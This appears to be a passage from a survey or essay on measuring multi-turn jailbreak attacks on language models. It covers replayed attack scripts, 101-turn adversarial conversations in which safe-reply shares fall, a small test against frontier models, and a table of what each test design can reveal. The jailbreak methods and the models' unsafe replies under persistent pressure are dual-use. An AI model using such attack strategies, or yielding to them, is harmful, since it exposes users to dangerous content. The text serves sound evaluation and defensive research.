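In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replay successful attacks. They remove some of the attacker's messages from the beginning of the conversation and send the rest word for word to a new session, where the model writes new replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that restores the attack's original score. Dividing it by the length of the original conversation gives a ratio between 0 and 1.

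In the main experiment, X-Teaming attacked Llama-3.3-70B with up to five messages per conversation, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 counting as success. Among 111 successful five-message attacks from a run on 1,500 requests, the ratio of messages needed to messages sent averaged 0.51, or about two and a half messages. For two-message conversations, the ratio averaged 0.73. Since it can only be 0.5 or 1 with two messages, about 54% of those attacks needed only the last message. A second attack program, tested on Llama-3.1-8B with a different judge, gave similar results.

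In one five-message conversation that the paper describes, the last message alone reached a score of 4 in a new session, and the last two together reached 5. The ratio was therefore two messages out of five, or 0.4. Wei and colleagues stress that the first three messages may still have helped the attacker discover the last two.

Evidence from replays bears on V_C more directly than a comparison between different attack programs, because a replay is a fixed script. When a replay succeeds, the attacker evidently didn't need to react to that session's replies, though finding the messages may have required interaction.

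However, the average ratio doesn't measure how often replays succeed. Even a replay of all the messages may fail to reach the original score. Wei and colleagues call the effective horizon "undefined" when this happens, but don't report how often it did. This is the most important missing number for comparing V_A with V_C, since a failed complete replay suggests that the original success may have depended on the replies or on luck.

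A calculation shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose each replay had a 20% chance of reaching the original score, regardless of how many messages it contained. If a tester tried the last message, then the last two, and so on up to all five, at least one replay would succeed for 67% of the attacks. The average ratio for those attacks alone would be 0.51, the same as the published figure, even though a complete replay would succeed only 20% of the time and the length of the script would make no difference.

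The real replays may have been much more reliable than those in the example, which shows only that testing short scripts first can produce a low ratio, because one of them may succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays could give more robust estimates. A tester should also retest the shortest successful script in new sessions and report its success rate alongside that of complete replays.

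The 67% success rate that Jain and colleagues found for replays is easier to interpret in this respect because it covers complete input lists. But each session had only one input, so the rate measures how reliable the attacks were, not how much an attacker gains by reacting within a conversation.

Wei and colleagues also measured the effect of letting failed attacks continue. They gave X-Teaming five messages for each of 159 HarmBench requests, then up to five more if it hadn't succeeded. The extra messages raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models. For example, the rate against GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 13.8% to 22.0%.

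A version that used extra queries to choose where to resume gained 17.4 points, but it used slightly fewer queries in total because it often finished sooner. The same change to ActorBreaker raised the gain from 14.2 to 19.2 points, but it also raised the average number of queries from 6.1 to 8.6. Two attackers with the same number of turns may therefore have different query budgets. None of the versions was committed, so all these gains concern search effort.

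### Long conversations

Most of these tests stop after ten messages or fewer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) uses conversations of 101 turns. Every message from either side counts as a turn, beginning with the model's first reply, so the model replies 51 times. The attacker is a second copy of the same model, instructed to keep pursuing a harmful request, and a safety classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe.

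The study covers three open-weight models and two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for information about weapons. In the short experiment, each side writes two alternative messages at every turn, and the study follows every resulting branch up to the model's sixth reply. The long experiment follows 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of safe replies.

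| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two thirds and three quarters of each decline had happened by the sixth reply. A ten-message test would therefore have shown most of the decline in these cases.

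These figures describe replies at a given point, not whole conversations. If 15% of the final replies are safe, then at least 85% of the conversations contain an unsafe reply. The true share may be higher, because a conversation that ends with a safe reply may contain an earlier unsafe one. According to this classifier, the lower bound on V_A for a conversation of 51 replies therefore ranges from 56% to 85%, depending on the model and request.

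The study didn't test a committed attacker, so it can't show whether the attacker had to react to the model's replies. A fixed list of 51 persistent messages might have produced the same decline. Salmani and Lewis also caution that they didn't isolate the effect of conversation length, because the number of messages, the user's earlier requests and the model's earlier replies all increase together.

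The share of safe replies can fall over a conversation without the model becoming easier to attack. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of failing at each reply until its first unsafe answer, and gives only unsafe answers after that. By the 51st reply, 0.98^51 ≈ 36% of the conversations would still be safe, although the chance of a first failure never changed. Reporting when each conversation first failed would distinguish this model from one that weakens over time.

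Salmani and Lewis found that the classifier rated more of the attacker's messages as safe later in the conversation, even as the model's replies became less safe. They suggest that the model's earlier concessions may make further ones more likely. If so, the chance of failure depends on earlier replies, and Maurer's condition for V_A = V_C doesn't hold. V_A and V_C could then differ, but they wouldn't have to. The attacker may also have pursued the same goal in wording that the classifier didn't recognize.

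*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small test of more capable models, found a different pattern. It ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker was a language model that saw the replies but not the judges' scores. It succeeded in four conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. In the others, the models tended to refuse more firmly in later rounds.

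Three of the four successes came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any replies, so they are committed attacks even though the attacker was able to react. The fourth, against GPT-5.2, came after the model refused and the attacker changed its approach. The message that succeeded might also have worked if the attacker had planned it in advance.

The sample is too small for general conclusions, since four successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from 8% to 55%. The attacking model also refused to write three of its messages, all in conversations with Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the others. But the test shows why a success rate should come with the round in which each attack succeeded. Without the rounds, readers could take a 27% success rate for a "multi-turn" attack to mean that the later turns produced most of the successes.

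The length and number of messages may matter less than their content. In controlled experiments, Li and colleagues found that success depended more on how deliberately an attack spread its goal over the conversation than on matched increases in length or in the number of queries. A long but poorly written script is therefore a weak test of V_C. The finding doesn't give adaptive attackers an advantage over committed ones, because a committed attacker can organize a fixed script just as deliberately.

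### What each design can show

The table assumes that the judge is accurate and that the tester reports results from new sessions, separate from those used to select the attack.

| Test design | What a high success rate shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed script in one session | V_C for that request is at least this high | Whether a better script exists, and whether reacting helps |
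| Repeated sessions without feedback | How much an attacker gains from extra attempts | Whether an attacker that learns between sessions would do better |
| Attempts in separate sessions, with feedback between them | How well the attacker searches for an attack | Whether reacting within a session helps |
| An interactive attacker alone | V_A is at least this high | Whether a fixed script would do as well |
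| Different fixed and interactive attack programs | Which program did better with that budget and judge | Whether the replies or the quality of the messages made the difference |
| Complete replays of every interactive session | Fixed messages can succeed this often, and any drop from the interactive rate shows what this attacker gained by reacting | Whether a better script would close the gap |
| Shortened replays of successful sessions | Some earlier messages weren't needed once the attacker had found the later ones | How often complete replays succeed, unless the tester reports it |
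| Share of unsafe replies at each turn | At least this share of conversations has failed by that turn | Whether length, earlier replies or the attacker's reactions caused the failures |
| The same transcripts under several judges | How much the success rate depends on the judge | Which judge is right, without people checking a sample |
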